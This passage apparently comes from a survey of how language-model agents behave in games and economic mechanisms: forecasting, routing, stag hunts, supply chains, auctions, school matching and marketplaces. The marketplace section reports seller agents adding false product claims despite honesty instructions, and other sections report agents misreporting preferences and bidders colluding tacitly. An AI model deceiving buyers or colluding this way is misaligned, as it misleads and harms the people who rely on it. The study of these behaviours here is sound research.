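Liu and colleagues ran a larger version with 50 GPT-5 agents, whose values for participation itself ranged from 0 to 49 in steps of 1. Each additional participant was worth 0.25 to the others in one condition and 0.75 in another. The researchers chose six prices at which the equilibrium number of participants would be 0, 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50, and asked every agent how many participants it expected.

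Without any history, the agents expected too few participants at low prices and too many at high ones. At the lowest and highest prices, errors can only go in that direction, because forecasts must be between 0 and 50 participants. The root-mean-square error was 6.7 participants with the weak network effect and 14.0 with the strong one.

A shared forecasting error matters more when the network effect is strong, because participation then depends more on what agents expect. If every agent's forecast of turnout is 10 too low, about 2.5 too few take part with the weak effect and 7.5 too few with the strong one. If agents then use each round's turnout as their next forecast, turnout after three rounds is about 4 too low with the strong effect but only 0.2 too low with the weak one. If the agents' forecasts were wrong in different directions, most of the errors would cancel in the total.

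In the repeated version, prices rose steadily, fell steadily, or swung above and below the middle by amounts that shrank (converging) or grew (diverging). The table gives the typical error when agents could see only the previous round and when they had the longest history.

| Prices | Weak effect, short history | Weak effect, long history | Strong effect, short history | Strong effect, long history |
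|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | 6.2 | 2.2 | 11.1 | 5.2 |
| Falling | 9.0 | 2.5 | 17.2 | 5.0 |
| Converging | 15.9 | 6.5 | 18.7 | 13.9 |
| Diverging | 17.2 | 4.3 | 18.7 | 9.1 |

A long history helped most when prices moved steadily. With irregular prices, agents did worse when they saw one past round than when they saw none, perhaps because they relied on the last turnout even though the price had changed sharply. With converging prices, even the longest history only brought the error back to roughly its level with no history. When prices fell steadily, the agents kept underestimating participation, as they would if their forecasts lagged behind the trend.

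These results concern the agents' forecasts in each round, not the payoffs they lost. Scoring against the equilibrium also counts an agent as wrong even when it correctly predicts that the others' pessimism will keep turnout low. The researchers controlled the prices and the amount of history, so they could measure how these affected forecasts, but they did not change one agent's forecast to see whether later forecasts changed too. The analysis uses 7,800 forecasts, which equals one run of six prices with 50 agents in each of the 26 conditions. A single run per condition cannot show how much of a result came from chance events early in the run.

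### How the presentation of history affects play

A language model learns about past rounds only from the text in its prompt, so the developer has to decide how to write that history. Goodyear, Guo and Johari (2025), in *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior*, compared eight ways of writing it. In each run, 18 GPT-4o agents chose routes through a road network for 40 rounds. The history was either a full record of an agent's earlier prompts and answers or a summary. It gave either the agent's payoffs or its regrets, and included either everyone's choices or only the agent's own.

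In the simpler network, each of two routes costs 210 plus 10 for every agent on it. It is an equilibrium for nine of the 18 agents to take each route, and everyone then pays 300. With the full record, the average number on each route was very close to nine, but the numbers swung widely around that average. The less crowded route typically held only about 15 per cent of the agents, or roughly three.

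If 15 agents are on one route and three on the other, each of the 15 pays 360 and would have paid 250 by switching alone. But if all 15 switch in the next round, all 18 are on the same route and each pays 390. A sample history in the paper shows such swings, with 13 agents on one route in round one, one in round two and 14 in round three. Each agent best-responds to the previous round, but they all move at once, so their choices are wrong for the current round. If they switched one at a time, they would reach an even split.

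When agents were given summaries instead of the full record, about 40 per cent of them took the less crowded route, and their average regret was a fifth to a quarter as high. Goodyear and colleagues read samples of the agents' reasoning and found that agents with the full record often considered only the latest round. The full record was longer than the summary and included the agent's own earlier reasoning, and either of these could have caused the difference.

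The other network adds a third route that uses the congested parts of both original routes. This route is never worse than the original two, whatever the other agents do, so in equilibrium all 18 take it. Everyone then pays 360, which is 60 more than without the third route, an effect called *Braess's paradox*. The table gives the average number of agents on the third route. In an earlier experiment with 18 people, an average of 14.8 took it.

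| What the history contained | Full record | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| Payoffs and everyone's choices | 4.7 | 10.9 |
| Payoffs and own choices | 8.3 | 15.9 |
| Regrets and everyone's choices | 9.9 | 17.4 |
| Regrets and own choices | 17.5 | 17.7 |

Showing agents their regrets brought them closer to equilibrium, probably because they no longer had to calculate how they would have done on the other routes. Leaving out the other agents' choices also brought them closer. But agents that played closer to equilibrium in this network generally earned less, because the equilibrium is bad for everyone.

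The study measured regret in each round and behaviour over whole runs. The researchers assigned how each run presented the history of play, and so showed that the presentation caused differences between runs. They did not test whether one agent's mistake caused later mistakes by others. Newer models may be less sensitive to how a developer presents the history.

### When reports may be false

The histories in the routing game were accurate. *Be Careful Who You Trust* (Liu, Dalton and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when some reports are false, using a stag hunt. In this game, an agent that chooses Stag earns 4 if enough agents choose it and nothing otherwise, while an agent that chooses Hare always earns 2. Groups of two, three or five copies of the same model played for up to four rounds. The agents chose in a fixed order, and each saw the earlier agents' announced choices and reasons.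 The seven models included GPT-5.2, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Llama 3.1 8B.

Before each run, software picked some agents at random. It then reversed every choice they made during the run. If one of these agents chose Stag, the others saw Hare with a newly written reason, and Hare also counted towards the result. The agents did not know which of them were affected or how many.

In groups of five that needed three Stag choices to succeed, software reversed some agents' choices. When it reversed one agent, the group met the requirement 97 per cent of the time both before and after the reversal. When it reversed four, the rate was 78 per cent before the reversals and 12 per cent after. Most of the drop in success from 97 to 12 per cent therefore came directly from the reversals, since reversing four agents in a group that all chose Stag leaves only one Stag choice.

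The agents whose choices the software left alone still departed from best-response play. They earned an average of 1.70 per turn when the software reversed the choices of three of the five agents, and 1.44 when it reversed four. They could have earned 2 by always choosing Hare, so they lost at least 0.30 and 0.56 per turn, respectively. They may have kept choosing Stag because the prompt told them to help the group reach the best equilibrium.

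Liu, Dalton and colleagues compared these agents' choices with three rules. Each rule estimates the probability q that another agent will announce Stag, then recommends Stag if its expected payoff is at least as high as Hare's. In a group of five where Stag needs three agents to succeed, the rules recommend Stag when q is at least about 0.39.

- The simple rule sets q to the share of Stag announcements so far in the current round.
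- The carryover rule combines that share with the estimate from the previous round.
- The weighted rule also gives more weight to agents whose past announcements matched the group's result.

Suppose the fourth agent has seen one Stag and two Hares. The simple rule gives q = 1/3 and recommends Hare. If the previous round's estimate was 0.9, the carryover rule gives q = 0.48 and recommends Stag.

None of these rules is an exact best response. In this example, if the fourth agent chooses Stag, the fifth sees two Stags out of four, and the simple rule recommends Stag to it too. If the fifth agent follows that rule and software reverses neither agent's choice, the group succeeds and the fourth agent earns 4. The fourth agent's best response is then Stag, the opposite of what the simple rule recommends to it.

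Over 2,852 decisions, the models' choices matched the simple rule 82.9 per cent of the time, the carryover rule 84.6 per cent and the weighted rule 85.0 per cent. These averages are too close to show which rule describes the models best. GPT-5.2 matched the weighted rule 95.7 per cent of the time, while Llama 3.1 8B matched each rule only about 62 per cent of the time. A high match rate does not establish that a model used the reports, because a model that always chose Stag could also match often if the rules mostly recommended Stag. Six of the seven models generally chose Stag more often as the estimated q rose further above the cutoff, which is stronger evidence that the models used the reports.

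An agent that had seen only Stag announcements was about 50 percentage points more likely to choose Stag than one that had seen only Hare announcements. This is consistent with false reports spreading through the group by changing later choices, but it does not prove it, because agents in the same run also shared the rest of their history. The reversals changed both what the agents saw and what counted towards the result. Measuring the effect of false reports alone would require falsifying the announcements while counting the original choices.

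In the study, reversing choices reduced the groups' success. False reports were associated with other agents' later decisions, but the study did not establish that they caused them. In a smaller test with three models, the success rate in the first round was 61 per cent with reversed choices and 82 per cent with random ones. By the third round, it was 71 per cent with either.

### Orders that grow along a supply chain

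Agents can also destabilise a group when each has accurate information but sees only its own part of the system. In *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity*, Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026) used the Beer Distribution Game, a standard exercise in which a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a manufacturer each order from the next. Customers buy between 0 and 8 units per round, and goods take two or three rounds to arrive. Each agent pays 0.5 per round for every unit in stock and 1 for every unit it owes a customer.

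Suppose a wholesaler is 4 units short and orders 4 extra, which will arrive in two rounds. In the next round it is still short, and if it ignores the goods already on their way, it orders another 4. Once both deliveries arrive, it has 4 units too many and cuts its next order by 4. Each order seems sensible given the stock on hand, but the distributor receives two large orders followed by a small one. If the distributor reacts the same way, the manufacturer sees still larger swings. This growth in swings is called the *bullwhip effect*.

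Jiang and colleagues ran the game 32 times for 20 rounds in each condition. All four models produced the bullwhip effect, with the variance of orders rising along the chain by 74 to 82 per cent. A statistical analysis of the orders suggested that the agents gave too little weight to goods on their way. A conventional program that took these goods into account produced no statistically significant bullwhip effect, so the game's structure does not make large swings in orders inevitable.

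The next table gives the chain's total cost and the average variance of orders when all four agents ran on the same model. With shared information, every agent could see the stock and unfilled orders of the whole chain.

| Model | Cost, own information | Cost, shared information | Variance, own information | Variance, shared information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 751 | 585 | 39.4 | 20.2 |
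| DeepSeek-R1 | 487 | 407 | 29.4 | 17.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 642 | 586 | 58.5 | 40.4 |
| GPT-5 | 567 | 412 | 31.4 | 13.7 |

Using a stronger model throughout the chain lowered the total cost, but upgrading a single agent could raise it. In tests without shared information, the researchers put one DeepSeek-R1 agent among DeepSeek-V3 agents, or one GPT-5 agent among GPT-4.1 agents. The stronger agent lowered its own cost but raised the total when it was the wholesaler, distributor or manufacturer. It may have come closer to a best response while making the others worse off.

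Jiang and colleagues chose which models played and what they could see, so they could measure how these choices affected whole runs. The explanation for the swings rests on a statistical pattern in individual orders. They did not alter one order at a time to follow its effects up the chain, and they did not compute a best response for any agent.

Some of the improvement with shared information may have come from the instruction to consider the whole chain. Agents that saw the whole chain's stock were told to use it "to make globally optimal decisions", whereas the others were told to rely only on their own position. Showing agents the same stock levels without that instruction would separate the two effects.

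## Consequences for mechanisms and deployed systems

A designer who replaces rule-based participants with language models needs to know which of the mechanism's guarantees will still hold. If a participant has a dominant strategy, it remains a best response however badly the others play. In mechanisms without dominant strategies, one participant's errors can make the intended behaviour a mistake for everyone else.

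Suppose a bidder values an item at 80 and has one rival, whose value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. In a second-price auction, where the winner pays the second-highest bid, bidding 80 is a dominant strategy. In a first-price auction, where the winner pays its own bid, each bidder bids half its value in equilibrium, so the bidder should offer 40. Suppose instead that the rival is a language model that bids only 30 per cent of its value. Its bids never exceed 30, so the bidder can always win by bidding just above 30 and earn almost 50, compared with 40 from the equilibrium bid. In the second-price auction, bidding 80 is still a best response.

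The dominant strategy also tends to be easier to play. Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*, measured the average distance between actual and theoretical bids as a percentage of the average theoretical bid. In their reconstruction of published experiments, people were off by 5.6 per cent in second-price auctions and 24.8 per cent in first-price ones. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash were also further off in first-price auctions. The small Llama-3-8B was further off in second-price ones, and GPT-5-mini, the only reasoning model in the study, bid almost exactly at equilibrium in both.

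### Honest rankings in matching markets

Mechanisms that assign people to schools or jobs allow a sharper test, because honesty is a dominant strategy in only some of them. Hoshino and colleagues had five agents rank five places, each with room for one agent. The agents ran on either GPT-5.2, with reasoning switched off, or Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each agent knew everyone's preferences, which made manipulation as easy as possible.

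*Random serial dictatorship* draws a random order and gives each agent in turn the remaining place it ranked highest. An agent's ranking cannot affect its position in the order, so ranking honestly is a dominant strategy. The agents' rankings were honest 99 to 100 per cent of the time, compared with 40 to 60 per cent in earlier experiments with people.

In *deferred acceptance*, agents apply to places in the order they ranked them. Each place provisionally holds its highest-priority applicant, dropping that applicant if one with higher priority applies later. Ranking places honestly is again a dominant strategy for applicants. In the two sets of preferences that allow a comparison, about 95 per cent of the models' rankings and about 55 per cent of people's were honest.

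The *Boston mechanism* works like deferred acceptance except that every acceptance is final. Suppose agents 1 and 2 both rank the schools X, Y, Z from best to worst, while agent 3 ranks them Y, Z, X. School X gives agent 1 priority, and school Y prefers agent 2 to agent 3.

| Agent 2's list | Agent 1 gets | Agent 2 gets | Agent 3 gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| X, Y, Z (honest) | X | Z | Y |
| Y, X, Z (false) | X | Y | Z |

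If agent 2 lists its preferences honestly, it loses X to agent 1, and by the time it applies to Y, agent 3 has permanently taken the place. By listing Y first, agent 2 gets its second choice instead of its last, taking the place agent 3 would have had. Under deferred acceptance, agent 2 would get Y with an honest list, because Y would drop agent 3 when agent 2 applied.

The models exploited this weakness. They were honest far less often under the Boston mechanism than under any other, and those that misreported their preferences often got a better place than they would have if everyone had been honest. That comparison does not prove that each lie was a best response, because several agents could lie in the same trial.

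Honesty is also a dominant strategy under *top trading cycles*, in which agents in effect swap places where they have priority, but Gemini's honesty rate was mostly between 70 and 90 per cent. Hoshino and colleagues suggest that the models may not have fully understood the more complicated procedure. The prompts did not name the mechanisms or their dominant strategies, but the agents' written reasoning sometimes did. Some of the honesty may therefore come from textbook knowledge, which would not help with a new mechanism such as AgentSociety.

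Even with these errors, deferred acceptance produced a stable matching at least 86 per cent of the time in every setting, compared with at most 60 per cent when the software paired agents and places at random to negotiate. A matching is stable when no agent and place would both rather be matched with each other.

### Markets that rely on compromise

Traders have no dominant strategy in a *double auction*, the format of most large stock exchanges. Buyers post bids, sellers post asks, and a trade takes place when one side meets the other's price. A trader that holds out for a better price may not trade at all, so its best response depends on how soon the others will concede. Economists trust the format largely because human traders in laboratories reach the efficient price without knowing it in advance, but that finding need not apply to language models.

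Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026), in *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, repeated an experiment that Vernon Smith published in 1962. Eleven buyers and eleven sellers each knew only their own limit price. Theory predicts six trades per round at $2.00. The table shows results from the fifth and last round, with the models' figures averaged over ten runs. Dispersion is the typical distance of prices from $2.00, as a percentage of $2.00.

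| Traders | Trades | Average price | Dispersion | Share of possible gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (1962) | 6 | $2.03 | 3.5% | – |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 6.2 | $2.13 | 11.7% | 91% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.1 | $2.24 | 28.1% | 72% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.5 | $1.82 | 15.6% | 67% |

Only GPT-5.4 mini moved steadily towards the equilibrium, as people did. Most of the models' offers improved on the previous offer by one cent. At that rate, closing a $1.50 gap takes about 150 orders, half of the 300 turns in a round. Gemini's traders typically accepted an offer once the gap had narrowed to about 50 cents, but GPT-5.4's mostly waited until the gap had almost closed, and as a result many profitable trades never happened.

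A longer round might have produced more trades, and the prompt mentioned an unspecified limit on orders. Struski and colleagues also did not calculate best responses. Conceding a cent at a time may be sensible against rivals that do the same, even though the group loses by it.

### How one bidder's mistake changes the best response of others

As Albayaydh and Zhao point out, honest bidding is a dominant strategy in a second-price auction only under certain conditions. In particular, each bidder must know what the item is worth to it. In a *common-value* auction, such as one for an oil field, the item is worth the same to everyone, but nobody knows how much. The highest bidder tends to be the one that overestimated the most, so a bidder that ignores this will often pay too much, a mistake called the *winner's curse*.

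Suppose a box contains two sums of money, each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 50. Each of two bidders sees one of the sums, and the winner takes both sums and pays the other's bid. In the equilibrium, each bids twice the sum it has seen. The table shows what happens to a bidder that has seen 30 if its rival starts bidding 20 more than its equilibrium bid.

| Rival's bids | Own bid | Average gain |
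|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 60 | 9 |
| 20 too high | 60 | 0 |
| 20 too high | 40 | 1 |

Against the aggressive rival, a bid of 60 still wins when the rival has seen between 10 and 20, but the box is then worth less than its price. The bidder does better by lowering its bid to 40, which avoids those wins, so the equilibrium bid is no longer the best response once the rival bids too aggressively. If the bidder knew that the item was worth 60 to it, the same aggression would cost it money but would not change its best bid.

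*How LLMs Reshape Equilibrium*, a 2026 conference paper, studied ChatGPT and DeepSeek agents in simulated common-value auctions. The agents bid too aggressively when their estimates were high and suffered the winner's curse, although feedback on past results reduced it. Equilibrium bids could stop being best responses against these agents, especially when the agents were aggressive. The equilibrium strategy was less reliable in larger auctions and when the item's value was more uncertain. The experiments used programs in place of human bidders, so they show how a person's best strategy would change but not whether people would find it.

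People seem to adjust their play when their opponents are language models. Teo cites a 2025 experiment by Barak and Costa-Gomes in which participants tried to guess a fraction of the group's average guess, a game whose equilibrium is the lowest possible number. Participants chose lower numbers against language models than against other people.

### Simpler strategies and wider margins

Designers can respond to imperfect participants by making the best strategy easier to recognise. In a sealed second-price auction, a bidder has to consider how each possible bid would fare against each possible rival. If the auctioneer instead raises the price until only one bidder remains, a bidder only has to check whether the price is still below what the item is worth to it. Shah and colleagues found that describing the sealed auction in this way brought GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku closer to honest bidding.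 It did not help Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was already close.

*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proposes describing a language model partly by how many steps ahead it can reliably evaluate the consequences of an action. A designer could then look for a mechanism whose best strategy requires looking no further ahead than the model reliably can. But simpler mechanisms can have other drawbacks. Random serial dictatorship does not use the schools' priorities, so in the example agent 2 might draw the first turn and take X, even though agent 1 wants X and has priority there.

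Another response is to penalize small errors lightly. AgentSociety instead applies its fine to an agent's whole payment, even when the error is small. In the earlier example, H was fined 64 for a report only 0.02 above R's competence. A fine of 100 times the excess would be 2, which would still make the false report unprofitable.

### A penalty tuned to noisy complaints

A designer can also tune a rule to data from the system that the rule governs. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* for a simulated marketplace where language models wrote product listings for competing sellers. Under competitive pressure, 63 to 80 per cent of the claims the models added were false, despite an instruction in the prompt to be honest.

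The platform in the simulation cannot check these claims. It sees only complaints, some of which come from satisfied buyers who complain by mistake, so a penalty on every complaint would hurt honest sellers too. Yang and colleagues therefore reduce a seller's reputation r, which runs from 0 to 1, by

penalty = c × (1 + λr) × max(0, D − τ)

Here D is the seller's complaint rate, c sets the overall severity of the penalty, and τ is the threshold below which there is none. In the main experiments, the rate of mistaken complaints was 5 per cent and τ was about 7.5 per cent. The platform can estimate the rate of mistaken complaints from its records of the sellers with the fewest complaints, if enough sellers are nearly honest.

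The term λr makes the penalty heavier for trusted sellers because buyers check their claims less carefully, so the same amount of lying leads to fewer complaints. With λ at 3.6 and a complaint rate of 27.5 per cent, the penalty is 0.2c for a seller with no reputation and 0.92c for a seller with a perfect one. The platform has to assume a value for λ because it cannot tell from complaints alone how many lies go unnoticed.

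Honest sellers kept all their sales under this rule, compared with 89 per cent when Yang and colleagues removed the threshold and 91 per cent under a flat penalty. Dishonest sellers lost reputation and therefore sales, which protected buyers.

But the penalty alone barely changed how much the sellers lied, even though lying now reduced their sales. Their behaviour changed only when the software followed each fall in reputation with a short reminder to watch their reputation and sales and to reconsider what might have lowered them. When the agents kept this reminder in memory, the share of false claims fell by about 60 percentage points for Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B, and by 17 to 34 points for GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. An unrelated note at the same moments had almost no effect. Just explaining the penalty in every prompt left about half of the claims false.

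An incentive can therefore fail because the participant does not connect a loss with its cause. A note in the prompt explaining the connection may be hard to use in a real marketplace, which seldom controls the prompts of its sellers' agents. The marketplace could send the note as a message instead, but a seller's software might ignore it.

The threshold also lets a careful seller lie a little for free. Suppose a misled buyer complains with probability d and a satisfied one with probability q. If a share f of buyers are misled, the complaint rate is df + q(1 − f). With the threshold a fraction m above q, the seller avoids any penalty as long as

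f ≤ mq / (d − q)

If q is 5 per cent, m is one half and d is 55 per cent, the seller can mislead 5 per cent of buyers without penalty. As d approaches the threshold, the rule stops working because complaints against liars become indistinguishable from noise.

### If the model or the prompt changes

Tuning may fail because the designer measures one model under one prompt, while participants can change both. *The Deterministic Horizon* argues that the same model can rank outcomes differently under different prompts, which would leave a designer without fixed preferences to tune to. In the matching experiments, GPT-5.2 was less honest when the prompt described a job market than when it described schools or nurseries, although the rules were identical. The effect of the mechanism on honesty also depended on the model. Gemini was generally more honest under a variant of deferred acceptance that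 rewards some lies than under top trading cycles, while GPT-5.2 was more honest under top trading cycles.

Some patterns seem more stable than others. In the July 2025 version of the auction study by Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2025), simple changes to the prompt had little effect on bids. In the September 2026 version, the models' errors differed from people's in size and often in direction, but the three large models without extended reasoning ranked the auctions' difficulty much as people did. A designer might therefore trust a ranking of mechanisms by difficulty more than a predicted error rate. The ranking still needs checking for each model, because Llama-3-8B's was reversed.

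A stronger reply is to tune the rule to the environment rather than the participant. The complaint threshold depends on how often satisfied buyers complain, which does not change when a seller upgrades its model. With the same added note in every case, the penalty gave better overall results than five alternatives for all four models. This defence does not apply to the note, whose effect varied widely between models.

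### Is closer best-response play desirable?

The case for better strategic play is strongest where a mechanism's guarantees are sound. In a matching market that uses deferred acceptance, every applicant that recognises its dominant strategy makes the result more stable. Better play can also help buyers in a marketplace whose rules have a loophole. Yang and colleagues calculated that a perfectly rational seller exploiting the complaint threshold would mislead 2.3% of buyers. Language models instructed to exploit it lied far more than such a seller would, and misled 24% to 35%.

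When the equilibrium itself is bad, departing from best-response play can improve outcomes. An agent that understands the Boston mechanism takes places from those that report honestly. *Tacit Bidder-Side Collusion* describes repeated auctions in which language-model bidders chose when to accept a payout posted by a platform. As the equilibrium model predicts, bidders in small auctions kept payouts above the competitive level without communicating. They competed again when there were more bidders. In the second game of *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, by contrast, agents with a cooperative prompt moved away from a wasteful equilibrium and settled near the highest joint payoff. In the Confidence Game, gpt-oss-120b's excessive caution spared a trusting user some of her losses.

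Publishing a mechanism's rules might encourage manipulation. An EU directive, which member states must adopt into national law by December 2026, requires platforms to explain in plain language how their algorithms manage workers. A driver could then give that explanation to a language model. Wang and Fielbaum (2026), in *When Disclosure Is Compulsory*, simulated this situation for 500 ride-hailing drivers in Manhattan. Each driver's agent ran on Jev, a model from TypeSafe AI, and aimed to maximise the driver's income.

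The platform paid idle drivers to move to other areas. Under a reactive rule, it sent them wherever it had just lost passengers. Under an anticipatory rule, it paid for a move only if the expected extra commission exceeded the payment.

| Rule | Offers accepted | Platform's daily profit |
|---|---|---|
| Reactive, hidden | 22% | $148,000 |
| Reactive, disclosed | 75% | $142,600 |
| Anticipatory, hidden | 19% | $151,000 |
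| Anticipatory, disclosed | 73% | $151,300 |

Driver agents that read the platform's rules complied with it more closely instead of manipulating it. Disclosing the rules still reduced profit by 3.7 per cent under the reactive rule, which had worked well only because drivers did not understand it. Before disclosure, they had declined most of the paid offers and then often moved for free to the places where the platform wanted them. Once they understood the offers, they accepted them, so the platform paid for moves that brought in no extra commission.

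These agents did not necessarily come closer to best response. Under the reactive rule, the drivers' average income fell slightly after disclosure. When 100 of the 500 drivers used an agent and the rest obeyed the platform, the drivers with agents earned $616 a day with the rules hidden and $602 with the rules disclosed. Under the reactive rule, drivers with agents gained $6 to $21 a day compared with full obedience, while the obedient drivers lost $3 to $7. Under the anticipatory rule, drivers with agents gained $71 to $90 and the obedient drivers also gained $2 to $10, because the agents found passengers whom nobody would otherwise have served.

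A designer should therefore work out what closer best-response play would lead to before aiming for it. If the outcome would be bad, changing the rule is safer than relying on participants to keep misunderstanding it.

### What to test before replacing rule-based participants

A deployer should first check whether switching to a language model is worthwhile. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026), purpose-built programs that updated their estimates by the rules of probability earned more than people or several leading language models in the same bargaining games. If the language model's advantage is in reading messages, it can do that while a program makes the final choice, as in the experiments where an algorithm selected which peer to consult.

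A short comprehension test can rule out unsuitable models with little effort. Wang and Fielbaum asked their agents up to 17 multiple-choice questions about the platform's rules before the simulation, and the agents answered all of them correctly. But passing is weak evidence of how an agent will act, as Fable 5's behavior in Malenfant's game illustrates.

Next, the deployer should put one language model among rule-based programs, where the deployer can calculate the model's best response, and compare its payoff with that of the program it would replace. The deployer should then test it against other language models, as *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* did, and increase their number in stages. Wang and Fielbaum ran fleets with 100, 250 and 500 agents and could see who lost income when only some drivers had an agent. At each stage, the deployer should record the other participants' payoffs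 and the result for the whole system, because GPT-5.4's slow bargaining would be easy to miss in a single trader's record.

The deployer should instruct some participants in the test to exploit the rules. Since a language model may do this badly, the deployer should also calculate the most that a perfectly rational participant could gain, as Yang and colleagues did for their complaint threshold. The deployer should vary the wording, the order of options and the description of the setting, and repeat every test whenever the model or the prompt changes.

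The number of trials should depend on how much harm an error would do. In the AgentSociety example, H had to be about 99.5 per cent sure that its neighbour would not fail for delegating to be worthwhile. To be 95 per cent confident that a language-model neighbour fails less than once in 200 times, a deployer would need about 600 independent trials without a failure. A hundred trials without a failure would rule out only failure rates above about 3 per cent, and at a 3 per cent failure rate H would lose far more than it gained by delegating.
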